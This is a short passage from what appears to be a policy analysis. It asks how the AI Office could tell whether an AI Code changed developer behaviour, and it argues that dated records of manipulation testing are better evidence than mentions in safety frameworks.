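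None of this would show whether the Code changed what developers do. To learn that, the AI Office would need to find out whether companies started testing for manipulation after they signed, how much they spent on the tests, and whether any result delayed a release or led to new safeguards. Records of testing would be better evidence than a mention of manipulation in a developer's framework, because a mention can be added quickly, while serious tests with human participants would take months and leave dated records.
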